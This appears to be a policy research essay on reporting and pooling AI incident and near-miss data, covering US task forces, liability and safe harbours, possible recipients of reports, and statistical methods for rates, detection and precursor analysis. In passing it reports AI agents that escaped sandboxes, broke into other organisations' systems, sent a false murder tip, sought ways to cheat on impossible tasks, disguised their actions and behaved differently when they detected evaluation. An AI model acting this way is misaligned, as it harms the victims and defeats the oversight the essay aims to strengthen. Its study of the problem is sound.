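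The agencies also want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only used those systems to reach its final target. Developers should give the victims' own responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the companies that supply test environments and infrastructure. This would fill a gap that Hugging Face's experience in July showed.

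In late September President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and in October its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a statement, reported on 9 October, in which the task force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. No new law backed this demand, and members did not discuss new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

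Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is designing a reporting system for developers, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In November he told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It is still unclear whether these standards will cover near misses, because the problems listed so far are mostly attacks and break-ins.

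Developers have made firmer promises about internal controls. After the task force met the companies that had signed the White House's AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), Reuters reported that they had promised to put their models' safety under the watch of both an in-house team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones Reuters listed requires companies to report incidents. The auditors might still help with pooling, since an auditor with access to the logs could notice events that the company had missed or preferred not to mention.

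Developers may end up with too many channels for voluntary reporting. Digital Policy Alert records that the administration launched another on 14 July, a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity called Gold Eagle. A developer whose agent exploits a software flaw may soon have four federal offices to report to voluntarily, besides any compulsory reports. American cybersecurity rules have already produced a great deal of duplicate reporting, and a pool can't work well if the evidence is split among four offices.

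One recent case shows that disclosure to the government can work. Three federal bodies confirmed in a joint statement on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The public statement did not identify the affected systems. This is a sensible way to share a dangerous finding, but this finding was also easy to share, because discovering a weakness in someone else's cryptography makes a developer look clever. It would be harder for a developer to disclose that its own agent had broken into a hospital, because that would make it look careless.

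The US and China have also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in September after a meeting between Trump and Xi. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed dialogue with China among the priorities for the task force. Such a channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked the other's systems and each government urgently needed to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. It is unlikely to add much to a pool of incident evidence, because the messages would presumably be secret and concern only the most serious incidents.

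### What a candid report can cost

Lawsuits are probably a developer's largest worry. On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, nine days later. No court has decided these claims, which Legal 500 describes as consumer protection cases. They aren't about escaped agents, but a state trying to prove that a company exaggerated its products' safety could use an internal report listing the times those products nearly caused harm.

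In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and the sums at stake can be very large. On 21 October a New Mexico court ordered Meta, a member of the Forum, to pay $25 billion in civil penalties over deceptive statements about privacy and other practices. Meta says it will appeal. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a company's lawyers would be right to care more about how a report might look in court than about the fine for omitting it.

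Legal privilege offers some protection. Communications in which a client seeks legal advice are normally exempt from discovery, as are many documents that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. An investigation that engineers carry out to keep a failure from recurring may not qualify. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank in 2020 to give plaintiffs a security company's report on the breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to regulators and dozens of employees, which weakened its claim.

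The October practices make this problem worse by asking developers to preserve model weights, logs, records of the agents' reasoning, and actions that safeguards rejected, to the extent an investigation needs them. Investigators need this evidence, but a plaintiff could use it too. National Law Review notes that the practices do not mention privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This advice is reasonable for each company, but it makes others less likely to learn from the findings, because a company can lose the privilege by sharing them with outsiders. National Law Review also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. A company that ignores the request for voluntary reports may then have to explain to a court why it did not report.

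Enforcement is a further concern. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will organise the department's criminal and civil AI cases and serve as its main contact with the White House task force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its stated targets are mostly foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, but include companies that break the law. One of its leaders wants to use legal tools as a deterrent and to strengthen routine reporting of AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. These aims conflict unless the department promises to keep routine reports away from prosecutors.

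The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, presents the same difficulty. In late September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the White House task force that is asking those companies to report their incidents immediately, so a developer can hardly assume that what it tells one body will not reach the other.

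Competition law is easier to manage. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical, unlike prices or business plans. A warning that agents can escape through a certain kind of server seems similarly technical. The risk grows when competitors decide together how to respond. If six developers agreed to delay their next models until all of them had fixed a flaw, a court might see the agreement as a safety measure or as a restriction of supply. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has a seat on the new task force, and the department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Asking the department to review a standard sharing agreement would take little effort.

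Trade secrets and security risks are good reasons to limit who can read a report. Confidentiality agreements and the Forum's limits on use help protect trade secrets, and withholding technical details from most readers keeps those details from attackers. These concerns justify sharing a restricted version of a report much better than they justify sharing nothing.

Suppose a developer expects that reporting an incident would cost it $10 million in legal fees and lost business. Hiding the incident would cost $50 million if outsiders found out, and the developer puts the chance of that at 10%. The expected cost of hiding it is therefore $5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not report. It would report if legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $4 million, or if the chance of discovery rose to 30%, which would raise the expected cost of hiding the incident to $15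 million.

Outsiders are often very unlikely to find out about a near miss, because nobody outside the developer noticed anything. Threats such as the task force's may therefore persuade a developer to admit to a break-in at another company, but they are much less likely to produce reports of near misses. Getting those reports requires someone to give developers little to lose by reporting, or to give inspectors access to their records.

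### The November call to limit liability

On 12 November the task force appeared to offer the protection developers had lacked, but news reports differ on who would get it.

The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk relayed a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed administration official. In this version, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The official said that agencies' standards for taking action over cyber incidents may be outdated and may deter companies from sharing important information.

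Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for a different group, companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences. Geller reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against these companies, and he quotes its reference to organisations that recently "had reasonable protections in place".

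Geller's version looks more likely. The words he quotes suit a victim of an attack much better than the developer of the agent that carried it out. The Reuters report carried by CNA, which draws on an administration statement, also separates the two subjects. It says the task force discussed standards for AI developers to report incidents, and options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Bloomberg's official may have conflated the two discussions. The relief could also cover AI companies as victims. If Geller is right, the relief would have helped Hugging Face after the July breach, but not OpenAI.

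Helping victims come forward is worthwhile because they hold records that the developer lacks, but it would not address the main reasons developers stay silent. Even under the more generous version, a White House task force can ask federal agencies to hold back but can't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing, so it would not affect the state cases against OpenAI. Twelve months is also short compared with the length of a lawsuit. Unless the relief permanently protects reports filed during the year, a cautious lawyer would tell a client to assume that someone will use them against the company once the year ends.

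A stronger protection already exists for some technical information, but it may soon expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they monitor their systems for defensive purposes and share "cyber threat indicators", which include vulnerabilities and methods of defeating security controls. Sharing these under the act does not break antitrust law, and giving them to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection. CNA reports that the act expires in December 2026. Defense One says that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the defence authorisation bill to extend the protections through 2035.

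The act will probably protect only part of a useful report about an AI agent, even if Congress renews it. The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited to reach the internet looks like a cyber threat indicator. The discovery that agents started looking for ways to cheat after receiving an impossible task looks much less like one, and a false murder tip sent through a police website may not involve a cyber threat at all. Yet the October practices ask developers to focus on explaining what the agent did. Congress could extend the definition to cover control incidents and near misses when it considers renewal, so that companies would have the same protection for sharing these explanations as for sharing technical flaws.

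### Should developers have to report near misses?

The Forum's answer is that they should share near misses voluntarily. The research organisation GovAI wants reporting to be compulsory. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
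3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

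The Forum objects that broad reporting duties would bury officials in trivial reports and discourage sharing. These objections have merit, even though its members have an obvious interest in making them. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* refers to one account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour by frontier labs' products. If companies had to make a legal filing every time an agent tried to reach a forbidden website, officials could easily miss the one agent that had found a way through. Short deadlines would also force companies to explain events before their engineers understood them.

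These objections are valid against a badly designed mandate, but a legislature could write one that avoids most of them. A developer could submit a quarterly table of how many near misses of each type it had found and how many hours its agents had run. It would write a full account only when, say, a single remaining safeguard had stopped an agent from reaching someone else's systems. The volume of reports need not be overwhelming, since NASA's analysts screen every report that aviation workers send them. The developer could explain a near miss some time after first giving notice of it.

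GovAI's best argument is that in 2026 the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. The Forum's agreement had been in force for more than a year by then. Voluntary channels will also tend to miss the developers with the most to hide, and a company that volunteers its near misses may look more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet. A universal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage. If all the large developers had to publish comparable counts, a high count might only reflect a careful search, especially if the developer also had to describe how it searched.

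A law can more easily compel a company to file a report than make the report candid. Near misses are especially hard to regulate because someone has to judge what could foreseeably have happened, and the person with the best information works for the developer. A company could decide that an agent had never been likely to escape, or it could avoid searching its logs. Compulsory investigations might also make engineers more guarded.

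GovAI's other proposals deal with some of this. Better attribution would make outsiders more likely to trace an agent to its developer, so staying silent would be riskier. Rules on preserving data would let an investigator check a developer's judgement that a near miss was trivial. Safe harbours would make it less risky to report honestly. A mandate without these measures could well produce the defensive paperwork that the Forum fears.

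A safe harbour might protect a developer's report and the analysis in it from use in enforcement or litigation, but leave the underlying logs available to regulators and to people who were harmed. Engineers could then write frankly about what went wrong without their words being used against the company, and victims could still sue. Medicine draws a similar line between a hospital's safety analysis and its patients' records. This design would work better than a promise not to fine developers for anything they report, which would let a reckless company escape fines by reporting and would still leave developers open to private lawsuits.

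The protection should also have conditions. A developer could lose it by reporting late, hiding relevant facts, failing to warn victims or ignoring a fault it had already reported. The protection would probably need an act of Congress, because federal agencies can't bind state courts on their own. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems prudent because nobody yet knows whether such a rule would make developers' reports more candid. A pilot could test this by comparing protected reports with what auditors later find in the logs.

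Developers might also be more candid if it were harder for them to benefit from missing evidence. The Law Commission of England and Wales is consulting until 14 January 2027 on changes to product liability. According to Legal 500's summary, the proposals include treating AI systems as products and, where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, presuming that a product was defective unless the defendant shows otherwise. A developer would then have a reason to keep good records and produce them. The proposals concern harm to consumers and would probably do little to make developers more candid about near misses.

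The Forum and GovAI may be closer than they appear. Both accept that serious and minor incidents need different treatment, and the Forum does not want developers to keep near misses to themselves. As in the nuclear industry, AI developers could have a duty to report the basic facts of a near miss to a regulator while sharing the engineering details among themselves. The two sides would still disagree about whether public authorities should know how many near misses occur, even when companies would rather not tell them. GovAI has the better argument, because without those numbers officials can't distinguish a safe developer from one that conceals its near misses.

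### Who should receive the reports?

The recipient's powers affect what companies are willing to say. A body that can punish developers can also demand evidence from them, but their reports will probably be carefully worded. Developers may tell more to a body without these powers, though it may be able to do less about what it learns.

| Recipient | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
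| Regulator | The EU's AI Office | Can demand missing details | Companies will tell it as little as they can |
| Government technical centre | CAISSI | Has expertise without the power to fine | The government of the day may influence it |
| Industry group | Frontier Model Forum | Reaches engineers who can fix the problem | Members decide what outsiders learn |
| Self-regulatory organisation | None yet for frontier AI | Can set rules for its members and discipline them | Competitors would be judging one another |
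| Neutral body | NASA, for aviation | Can promise confidentiality credibly | Cannot order anyone to act |

NIST sets standards and does not punish companies, so its centre, CAISSI, could play a role like the one NASA plays for pilots. But the Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The Associated Press relied on unnamed sources and said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

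Because of those concerns, a developer might fear that an embarrassing report would reach officials who are negotiating with it over something else. The public might fear that the White House would play down an incident because it wants American companies to stay ahead. Either fear can do damage even if it is unfounded, because companies decide whether to report based on what they expect to happen. A law that barred CAISSI from passing identifiable reports to political staff would help more than an assurance that it doesn't.

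The NSA would be an odder choice, better suited to receiving the sensitive parts of a few reports than to running the pool. It can handle secret technical material, which is useful if a report describes how to defeat a safeguard. But it is an intelligence agency, so foreign victims of an American AI agent may hesitate to give it their server records, and it can't easily publish what it learns.

An industry group avoids these political problems and can move fast. If one Forum member finds a flaw in a test environment, its engineers can tell their counterparts at the other five directly. The Forum could also analyse near misses for its members, as INPO does for nuclear plants. But INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant, while the Forum does not describe any power to inspect members or penalise them for withholding information. If only the Forum received reports, the public would have to take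 its word that the system worked.

A self-regulatory organisation would have more authority over its members. Daws reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the companies set one up for safety and security standards. The best-known American example is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them and can fine them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton used to chair that commission, so he knows the model well. A similar body for AI could require its members to report near misses without waiting for Congress to define them. But a handful of rivals would have to discipline one another, and the largest could shape the rules to suit themselves. The body would need government supervision, partly to prevent this and partly to reduce the risk under competition law.

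A neutral body seems best placed to collect detailed near-miss reports. It could take them from developers, test suppliers, employees and victims, remove the names and look for patterns that no single contributor could see. Developers would not have to confide in a rival or a prosecutor, but the body would need secure funding and staff who understand the systems. It would also need a regulator that could step in when a developer ignores its warning about a serious flaw. The industry is so small that removing names will not fully hide a company's identity, so the law would also have to protect confidentiality.

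No single recipient has all the necessary qualities, so several will probably share the work. A regulator could receive short compulsory notices, a neutral body the fuller accounts, and the Forum urgent technical warnings. An analyst might then count one incident three times, because each body would have described it differently. Giving each incident a single case number that all three bodies use would prevent this with almost no extra work.

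## What can be inferred from pooled reports?

An analyst can't simply add up reports from several developers. Developers may describe similar events differently, some events will be missing from the pool, and even a complete count doesn't show how often things go wrong.

### Making the records comparable

The OECD built its common reporting form from four existing resources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls, and its own AI Incidents Monitor. Perset and colleagues kept a criterion if at least three of the four already used it, or if it added an essential detail. According to the OECD, feedback from policymakers and AI experts also influenced which criteria were chosen. This method is sensible for reaching agreement, but it favours information that public collections already hold. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may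 want further details about causes and mitigations from parties with privileged access, which in practice often means developers.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes that compulsory reports include the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, this list treats near misses as incidents and includes the documents in which developers describe their models and data. CSET also recommends an independent investigative agency, because some of the information won't be apparent when someone first files a report.

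The template that Sidhu and colleagues published in 2026 is best suited to incomplete knowledge. The recipient gives each case a number, which links the first report to later ones. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They also describe what the system did separately from what may have caused it, so they can correct the cause later without rewriting the description of the event. The template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal. The European Commission's template doesn't define it, so one person could enter the day the harm stopped and another the day someone fixed the system.

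However, the template suits harm in ordinary use better than near misses in tests. Its compulsory list of harm types has no entry for "none", so a developer whose gateway stopped an agent in time would have to tick "other". Safeguards share an optional free-text field with limitations and mitigations. A pool that covers control incidents would need something closer to this:

| Field | What an analyst would use it for |
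|---|---|
| One case number, shared by all recipients | Counting each event once |
| Model and version | Separating old models from new ones |
| Conditions: test or ordinary use, tools, internet access, safeguards switched off | Comparing like with like |
| What the agent did, apart from the suspected cause | Reclassifying the event later |
| Each safeguard, and whether it failed, held or never came into play | Estimating how close the event came to an accident |
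| How someone found the event, and how the developer searched | Estimating how many events went unnoticed |
| Agent-hours or runs in the same period, including uneventful ones | Calculating a rate |

Duplicates are fairly easy to handle when several people describe one event. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and counts the reports about it separately. Incident 1533, in which a Mississippi judge reportedly sanctioned four lawyers over invented legal citations, had one report. A famous case might have dozens, so counting reports instead of incidents would partly measure publicity.

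Repeated failures are harder to count. The UK institute's 19 actions, for example, occurred in 10 runs. A pool could record actions, events and underlying causes separately and link them. An engineer looking for faults to fix would then count causes, while an insurer would probably count events.

### Why one database keeps several classifications

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because people who agree on the facts of an incident may still want to classify it differently. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme records a system's purpose, the technology it used and why it failed, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". CSET's scheme covers harm, separating tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm. Two more schemes come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One classifies causes by who or what acted, whether the act was intentional,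 and when it happened. The other sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

The variety of events also makes a single scheme difficult. The AI Incident Database gives examples that have almost nothing in common as engineering failures: a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and faked faces that got past a bank-style identity check.

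Agarwal and Nene, in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), argue for one unified scheme, because databases that record different fields are hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause trouble because they determine who must report what, whereas classifications can coexist because they answer different questions. This seems right, but nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so an analyst who filters by cause sees only the cases that someone has labelled. Categories also become outdated, and a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". Keeping a plain description of each event lets later analysts reclassify it.

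### How much a single channel misses

Even good records cover only the events that are reported. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how much is left out of one channel, companies' reports to the US securities regulator. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

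Only four incidents appeared in the filings as identifiable events. For three more, the company mentioned a lawsuit or another formal consequence without clearly describing the incident. Together these make seven disclosures (2.3%), or five on a stricter reading of the legal cases. For another 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about a similar technology or kind of harm, and the language matched both in just 84 of them. An investor could therefore read that a company's algorithms might cause harm without learning that they had reportedly already done so.

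The incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve large costs or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. This pattern shows how a reporting channel's purpose affects which incidents are reported through it. Companies need not tell investors about every incident, so the missing disclosures don't show that anyone broke the law. Seven cases were too few to determine whether companies disclosed severe incidents more often than mild ones.

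The list of 307 was itself selective. The database depends on publicity, and the researchers had to leave out 243 incidents at private companies, 398 with no identifiable organisation, and 400 whose organisation they could not match with confidence. The 2.3% therefore applies only to publicised incidents at identifiable listed companies, and the figure for incidents that never became public is unknown.

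### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret without data on how much AI systems are used. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be better at detecting or reporting failures, or companies may have deployed twice as much AI. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. TIME calls it unsurprising that major AI companies appear most often in incident records, given their market share.

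Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven, although the mileage has to come from a source other than the crash reports. Hiring is more typical, because no regulator knows how many individual decisions AI influences, even though an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants.

In medicine, the denominator for a rate of harm could be the number of outputs an AI system produces, decisions in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, or patient encounters in which the system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the rate per output can be much lower than the rate per encounter. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their records flagged them, but most records don't.

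The choice of denominator matters just as much for agents. Suppose an old model and a new one each cause 10 near misses in 1,000 tasks, but the old model takes ten hours per task and the new one takes five. They have the same rate per task, but the new model has twice as many near misses per hour, only because it works faster. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs the rate per task, while someone deciding how many staff should watch the agents needs the rate per hour. A pool should probably collect both.

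An average can also hide large differences. Santoro wants healthcare rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. For agents, the equivalent would be separate rates for each model version, for tests and ordinary use, and for agents with and without internet access.

### Three invented developers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Developers A, B and C report their near misses and the number of hours their agents ran.

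| Developer | Near misses | Million agent-hours | Raw rate per million | Adjusted rate per million | 95% range for adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 4.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 2.1 to 5.9 |

B had no near misses, but it has run its agents for only half a million hours. The three developers together had 16 near misses in 5.5 million hours, or 2.9 per million. A developer with that average rate would have no near misses in half a million hours about 23% of the time, so B may have been lucky.

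The adjusted rates allow for luck by combining each developer's record with a prior, which is an assumption about what rates are plausible before seeing that record. The prior here is a gamma distribution, a curve often used for rates because it excludes negative values. Its mean is 3 near misses per million hours, and it carries as much weight as having already watched one million hours and seen three near misses. If a developer then reports x near misses in t million hours, the estimate is:

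adjusted rate = (3 + x) ÷ (1 + t)

The formula comes from multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed count. If near misses happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing x of them in t million hours is proportional to λˣe^(−λt). The prior is a gamma distribution proportional to λ²e^(−λ). The product is proportional to λ^(x+2)e^(−λ(t+1)), which is another gamma distribution. Its mean is (3 + x) ÷ (1 + t).

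This adjustment pulls every developer's estimate towards the shared mean of 3, most strongly for those with the least data. B's own record gets a weight of one third, so its estimate rises from 0 to 2.0. C's record gets a weight of three quarters, so its estimate falls only from 4 to 3.75. The adjustment also makes small developers' estimates more stable. If B had one near miss, its raw rate would rise from 0 to 2, but its adjusted rate would rise only from 2.0 to 2.7.

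The analyst has to judge how strongly to pull the estimates toward the prior. If the prior had the weight of ten million hours instead of one million, the estimates for A and C would be nearly equal, at 2.8 and 3.2. With hundreds of developers, an analyst could estimate from the data how much their true rates vary and set the weight accordingly, but a handful of developers provides too little data to do this well. The method also assumes that the developers are broadly similar, so it tends to underestimate the rate of a careless newcomer and overestimate that of a careful one.

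On these assumptions, there is about an 87% chance that C's true rate is higher than A's. A regulator might reasonably inspect C first.

### Events that nobody found

It would be a mistake to conclude from these reports that C has more near misses per hour than A if C searches harder for them. Suppose A finds 20% of its near misses and C finds 80%. A's 4 reports then imply about 20 near misses in 2 million hours, or 10 per million. C's 12 reports imply 15 in 3 million hours, or 5 per million. C would then have half A's rate of near misses, despite reporting twice as many per hour, because it finds a larger share of them.

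The pull towards the mean doesn't fix this, because it corrects for luck and not for poor detection. More data wouldn't help either. If A ran its agents for ten times as long and still missed 80% of events, the analyst would become more confident in the wrong answer.

The corrected figures are also uncertain. Allowing for chance alone, A's rate could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 26 per million, and C's from 2.6 to 8.7. The reversal depends on A finding only 20% of its events. If it found 40%, its corrected rate would equal C's. Dividing by a detection rate can't change B's rate, because B's count is zero.

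So an analyst needs evidence about what share of events is detected. A developer could plant artificial near misses in its logs and see how many its reviewers find. An auditor could read a random sample of transcripts in full. Or the analyst could compare two separate ways of finding events. Suppose an automated search finds 30 near misses, staff independently report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The search found 12 of the 20 that staff reported, which suggests it finds 60% of all events. The true total would then be about 50, compared with the 38 on the two lists combined.

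The weak point of this method is its assumption that the two lists are independent. Conspicuous events are likely to appear on both, which makes detection look better than it is. Chincholikar and Chawla's data can't be used for such an estimate, because they searched the filings only for incidents already in the database.

The limited evidence suggests that automated searches miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Anthropic's first review of its transcripts found break-ins at three organisations but missed a fourth, so it found at most three quarters of them. It would not be very surprising if one developer detected 20% of its incidents and another detected 80%.

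### From near misses to expected accidents

Near misses also differ in how close they came to being accidents. An agent that a gateway blocks from a forbidden website is much less worrying than one that gets into a hospital's network and stops only because a password fails. In precursor analysis, analysts estimate the probability that each near miss would have become an accident, given the safeguards that remained.

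The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses this method on reactor events. Its analysts establish what failed and which safety equipment was still available, then use a model of the plant, built partly from fault trees, to calculate the probability that damage to the reactor core would have followed. The probability is low if one pump fails while two others are available, but much higher if those two are out for repair.

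In the hospital case, suppose the password check stops nine intruders in ten and an alarm leads staff to stop four out of five of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, the probability of an accident is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If an agent clever enough to get past the password check can also avoid setting off the alarm, the probability is closer to 10%.

Adding up these probabilities gives the number of accidents to expect from a set of near misses, even if no accident has happened yet. Suppose that of the 16 near misses in the invented pool, 14 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, one had a 1 in 50 chance and one had a 1 in 10 chance. The sum is 0.014 + 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.134 expected accidents in 5.5 million hours. That is about one accident per 41 million hours.

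The sum is valid even if the near misses are connected, although connected accidents would be more likely to cluster. But one of the 16 near misses accounts for three quarters of the sum. If a second analyst put its chance of becoming an accident at 1 in 100, the sum would fall by two thirds. The sum also covers only accidents that would have developed from reported near misses, so it will be too low if developers miss events or if some accidents give no warning.

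The NRC can draw on decades of data about reactor equipment, but no comparable record exists for AI safeguards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that historical data are sparse or absent for unlikely but severe risks, and warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. For now, precursor analysis of AI incidents is more useful for deciding which near misses to investigate first than for predicting accidents. The near miss estimated at 1 in 10 would still deserve attention if the true figure were 1 in 30.

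### When no accident has happened

A record without accidents puts an upper limit on the risk, though the limit is often higher than one would like. If n comparable trials have passed without an accident, the probability of an accident per trial is unlikely to be more than about 3/n. If that probability were p, the chance of getting through n trials safely would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n and is lower still for larger p.

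After 1,000 clean runs, the risk per run could still be 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The same rule applies to hours, so after half a million hours without a near miss, B could still have a rate of up to 6 per million hours, which is higher than C's raw rate. This limit also assumes that B would have noticed every near miss.

Chincholikar and Chawla used this kind of bound to check their own work. They read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents they had classified as undisclosed and found no disclosures that their search had missed. The quick rule gives an upper limit of 7.5% for the share of disclosures missed, and their exact calculation gives 7.2%.

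But the 40 checks were not quite comparable trials. Twenty came from the 278 incidents with general risk language and 20 from the 22 with no related language. With only 20 checks, the limit for the larger group is about 14%, or 39 missed disclosures. Even at that limit, about 85% of the 307 incidents would be missing from the filings, so the study's main finding holds. Such limits can depend heavily on whether the trials are comparable, which is where AI agents cause the most difficulty.

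### Do these methods work for AI agents?

Developers replace their models often. Suppose a developer has run six models in succession for half a million hours each, without an accident. The combined record of three million hours limits the rate to about one accident per million hours, but the newest model's own record limits it only to six per million. The older hours provide some evidence about the newest model, especially if the safeguards around it haven't changed, but nobody has a good method for deciding how much weight to give them. Similarly, a near miss that leads to a repair is no longer a good guide to what will happen next.

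Copies of one model also tend to fail together. The formulas above assume that each run or near miss is independent, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, many of them reading one another's notes. Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each batch, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a batch are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With a modest ρ of 0.1, 1,000 clean runs in batches of 100 provide only as much evidence as about 92 independent runs, and the limit on the risk per run rises from 0.3% to 3.3%. If every copy in a batch always did the same thing, the 1,000 runs would provide only as much evidence as 10 independent runs.

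The securities study has a mild version of this problem, since Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of its incidents. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole companies, which widened the range for the undisclosed share from 95.4–99.1% to 93.9–99.6%. That made little difference to such a lopsided result, but similar widening could easily change the conclusion of a close comparison between two developers.

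Agents may also behave differently when someone is watching. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use. Some of Trajectory Labs' agents also worked out that they were using a copy of Epoch's website. If agents behave better under test, a million clean test runs can't be counted as a million trials of ordinary use. Tests could also make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use, because some tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

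Agents that conceal their actions would distort the statistics more than agents that behave better when tested. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach found agents disguising some of their actions, though only in small ways. If a later model were better at this, its developer would detect fewer near misses and report a lower rate. An analyst who assumed that the developer detected the same share of near misses in both models would conclude that the new model was safer.

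Rao and colleagues also point out that a model can respond differently to identical inputs. A developer that reruns a reported input once and sees no failure has therefore not disproved the report.

Because of these problems, pooled reports can't currently provide a reliable accident rate for frontier AI agents. They are also a poor basis for ranking developers, since a ranking would mostly reward companies that don't look for their near misses. Trends over time are equally doubtful unless the developer kept its search methods the same and the analyst can separate the model versions.

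### Causes and safeguards

Other conclusions need much less evidence. A single verified report is enough to show that a failure can happen, and reports from several developers show that it isn't limited to one of them. Both conclusions hold even if other events go unreported. The main danger is counting one event several times, or treating two accounts as independent when they are based on the same logs.

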